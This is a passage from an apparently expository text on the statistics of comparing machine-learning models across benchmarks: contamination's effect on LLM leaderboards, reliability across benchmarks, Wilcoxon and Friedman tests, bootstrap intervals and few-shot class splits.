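If a change in the collection process affects all models equally, it cancels in the difference between them, just as the difficulty of a shared task cancels in a paired comparison. On ImageNet, the model that ranked first on the old images led ResNet-152, a widely used network, by 4.6 points on those images and 5.2 on the new ones, although both models' scores fell by about 11 points. Only models with close scores changed order. The first-ranked model fell to third on the new images, and the fourth-ranked model, which had trailed it by 0.4 points, rose to first.

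In *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, Xiao and Cheng (2026) ranked 47 public language models on four benchmarks, using the original questions, paraphrases and newly generated equivalents. The correlation between the original and paraphrased rankings was 0.997, where 1 means an identical order, and no model moved more than three places. The correlation between the original rankings and those from the newly generated questions was 0.972. Exposure to the original questions had raised most models' scores by similar amounts.

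Xiao and Cheng then added models deliberately trained on GSM8K test questions. Two of them fell 10 and 17 places when paraphrases replaced the original questions, so their method can detect this kind of unfair advantage. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) also finds that paraphrasing changes scores more than rankings.

Model rankings are less stable on a single subject than on an average over several. *YourBench* (2025) generated new questions for seven MMLU subjects from Wikipedia articles. The new questions were harder, but the order of the models' average scores stayed exactly the same. Across single subjects, the rank correlation between old and new scores was only 0.30. The mix of subjects matters for the same reason. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) selected questions in several ways and found that a model's accuracy varied by an average of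 3.4 points in English and 5.0 in Korean, which also changed the rankings.

Xiao and Cheng's models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer models can differ far more in their exposure to test problems. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* tested four base models, which are language models before the training that turns them into assistants, by letting each continue writing after it had answered a question. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, and 80% of those in GSM8K, complete with answers. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% and 0.8%, respectively.

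Counting every reproduced item as wrong lowers ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks from 85.2% to 68.6% and moves it from first to last. The other three models lose between 1.3 and 5.0 points. This adjustment doesn't predict scores on new questions, because a model may have memorized an item that it could also solve. The published GSM8K figures imply that ERNIE solved about 86% of the problems it did not reproduce, compared with 91% of all problems. Some of the unreproduced problems may also have been in its training data, so only new questions could establish its rank.

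### From ten datasets to an eleventh

A rebuilt test set is collected by the original procedure, but another dataset differs in subject, classes and source. Suppose method A beats method B by an average of 1 point over ten datasets. The standard error of the lead is 0.25 points on each dataset, and the ten leads have a standard deviation of 3 points. The table gives three intervals for A's lead.

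| What the interval describes | Half-width | 95% interval (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Average lead on these ten datasets | 1.96 × 0.25/√10 | 1 ± 0.15 |
| Average lead over all datasets of this kind | 2.26 × 3/√10 | 1 ± 2.1 |
| Lead on an eleventh dataset | 2.26 × 3 × √(1 + 1/10) | 1 ± 7.1 |

A is clearly better on these ten datasets, but B has about a 38% chance of winning on an eleventh. Larger test sets would shrink the first interval but hardly change the others. The last two rows assume that the ten datasets are a random sample and that the leads are normally distributed.

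Rankings can change considerably between datasets. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) compared models' ranks on commonsense tests with their ranks on other language tasks and found that models typically moved six or seven places.

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, estimated how much the choice of benchmark affects rankings of AI agents. They define reliability as

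σ_M² / (σ_M² + σ_δ²),

where σ_M² is the variance of the lasting differences between models and σ_δ² the variance of everything else that can change their order. Part of σ_δ² arises because some benchmarks suit some models better. This part shrinks with the number of benchmarks but not with the number of tasks in each.

Hardy and colleagues project that, with the total number of tasks fixed, reliability would be 0.44 with one benchmark and 0.75 with nine. By the reliability formula, spreading the tasks over nine benchmarks cuts the error variance σ_δ² to about a quarter. The reduction is less than ninefold because some of the variance comes from sources other than the benchmarks, such as the harness that runs the model.

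They also checked their estimates against four other benchmarks. On average, the estimates ordered about 89% of model pairs the same way as the other benchmark, compared with 73% for a simple average of scores. The check used only 6 to 20 models per benchmark, and two of the four are closely related to benchmarks in the original nine. Results also depend on which models are included, so *SHELF* (2026), which compares rankings of 24 text-processing models on different book collections, computes its intervals by resampling the models.

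### Tests that count datasets

In 2006, Janez Demšar proposed tests that use each dataset as one observation. *Time for a change* (2016) describes the version for two methods, A and B. The researcher computes the average difference between them on each dataset, then applies the Wilcoxon signed-rank test to these differences. The test ranks the differences from smallest to largest, ignoring their signs, and adds up the ranks separately for A's wins and B's wins. With ten datasets, the smaller total must be 8 or less for significance at the 5% level. If B wins on two datasets and those differences rank third and sixth, its total is 9 and the result isn't significant.

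For more than two methods, *Comparison of 14 different families of classification algorithms on 115 binary datasets* (2016) follows Demšar in starting with the Friedman test. The researcher ranks the k methods on each of N datasets and averages the ranks of each method j to get Rⱼ. *Benchmarking missing-values approaches for predictive models on health databases* (2022) gives the statistic as

χ² = [12N / (k(k + 1))] × [Σ Rⱼ² − k(k + 1)²/4].

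For three methods with average ranks of 1.5, 2.0 and 2.5 on ten datasets, χ² is 5.0, below the 5% threshold of 5.99. The same average ranks on 20 datasets would give 10.0, which is significant. The formula doesn't use the number of test items in each dataset.

If the Friedman test finds a difference, Demšar's procedure uses the Nemenyi test to compare pairs of methods by their average ranks. But average ranks depend on which other methods are included. *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?* (2015) compared two versions of the naive Bayes classifier on 54 datasets and found that the test result for this pair changed depending on which other methods were included, even though their accuracies stayed the same. *The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018) therefore replaces the Nemenyi test with signed-rank tests for each pair and corrects for the number of tests.

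These tests assume the datasets were drawn independently from a larger population of datasets, but researchers usually use whatever datasets are available. Datasets from the same laboratory or the same kind of sensor may form a cluster, which the tests don't account for.

Shchur, Ansari and colleagues (2025) instead use the bootstrap in *fev-bench*, a benchmark of 100 forecasting tasks from 96 datasets in areas such as energy, retail and health. They resample whole tasks, keeping all the models' errors on each task together. They report how often one model beats another and by what percentage it reduces the error on average.

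A model that wins 60 of the 100 tasks has a win rate of 60% ± about 9.6 points, which just excludes 50%. Shchur and colleagues say the intervals show how conclusions vary "under alternative benchmark compositions". This is accurate if the alternatives resemble the tasks they chose. They collected public datasets to cover many applications and did not sample from a list. Energy supplies 26 of the datasets, cloud computing and retail 20 each, and nature five, and the resampled benchmarks have roughly the same mix.

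The bootstrap also treats the tasks as independent. If results within an area had a correlation of 0.1, an interval meant to cover other areas would need to be about 1.6 times as wide. A company that forecasts only retail sales should look at the retail tasks, but with 20 of them, the interval for the same win rate would be about ± 21 points.

### Few-shot training and test classes

Many few-shot methods train on thousands of tasks, and the theory behind them usually assumes that training and test tasks come from the same distribution. *Two Sides of Meta-Learning Evaluation* (Setlur, Li and Smith, 2021) points out that the standard benchmarks violate this assumption because their training and test classes don't overlap. If every task drew five of miniImageNet's 100 classes at random, one task would have a 32% chance of avoiding the 20 test classes, and ten tasks would have about a 1 in 90,000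 chance of all avoiding them, so thousands of training tasks would almost certainly include some test classes.

Setlur and colleagues compared methods on miniImageNet and on benchmarks where training and test tasks do share a distribution. One such benchmark is built from Zappos, a collection of shoe images, and each task is to learn a customer's taste in shoes from a few examples. The table gives the accuracies of three methods. The Zappos results use 50 training tasks.

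| Method | Shoes: same distribution | MiniImageNet: new classes |
|---|---|---|
| Prototypical networks | 77.67 ± 0.17 | 76.22 ± 0.14 |
| Ridge regression | 74.75 ± 0.16 | 77.20 ± 0.15 |
| Support vector machine | 74.06 ± 0.17 | 77.72 ± 0.15 |

The order reverses, and the differences are many times larger than the intervals. On miniImageNet, the intervals also leave out the class-level variance.

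Shoes and general photographs also differ in other ways, so the separation of classes may not have caused this reversal. Setlur and colleagues therefore added unused photographs of the training classes to four standard benchmarks, which lets evaluators test a method on both training classes and new classes from the same source. They found that some design choices improve accuracy on new classes but reduce it on new tasks built from the training classes.
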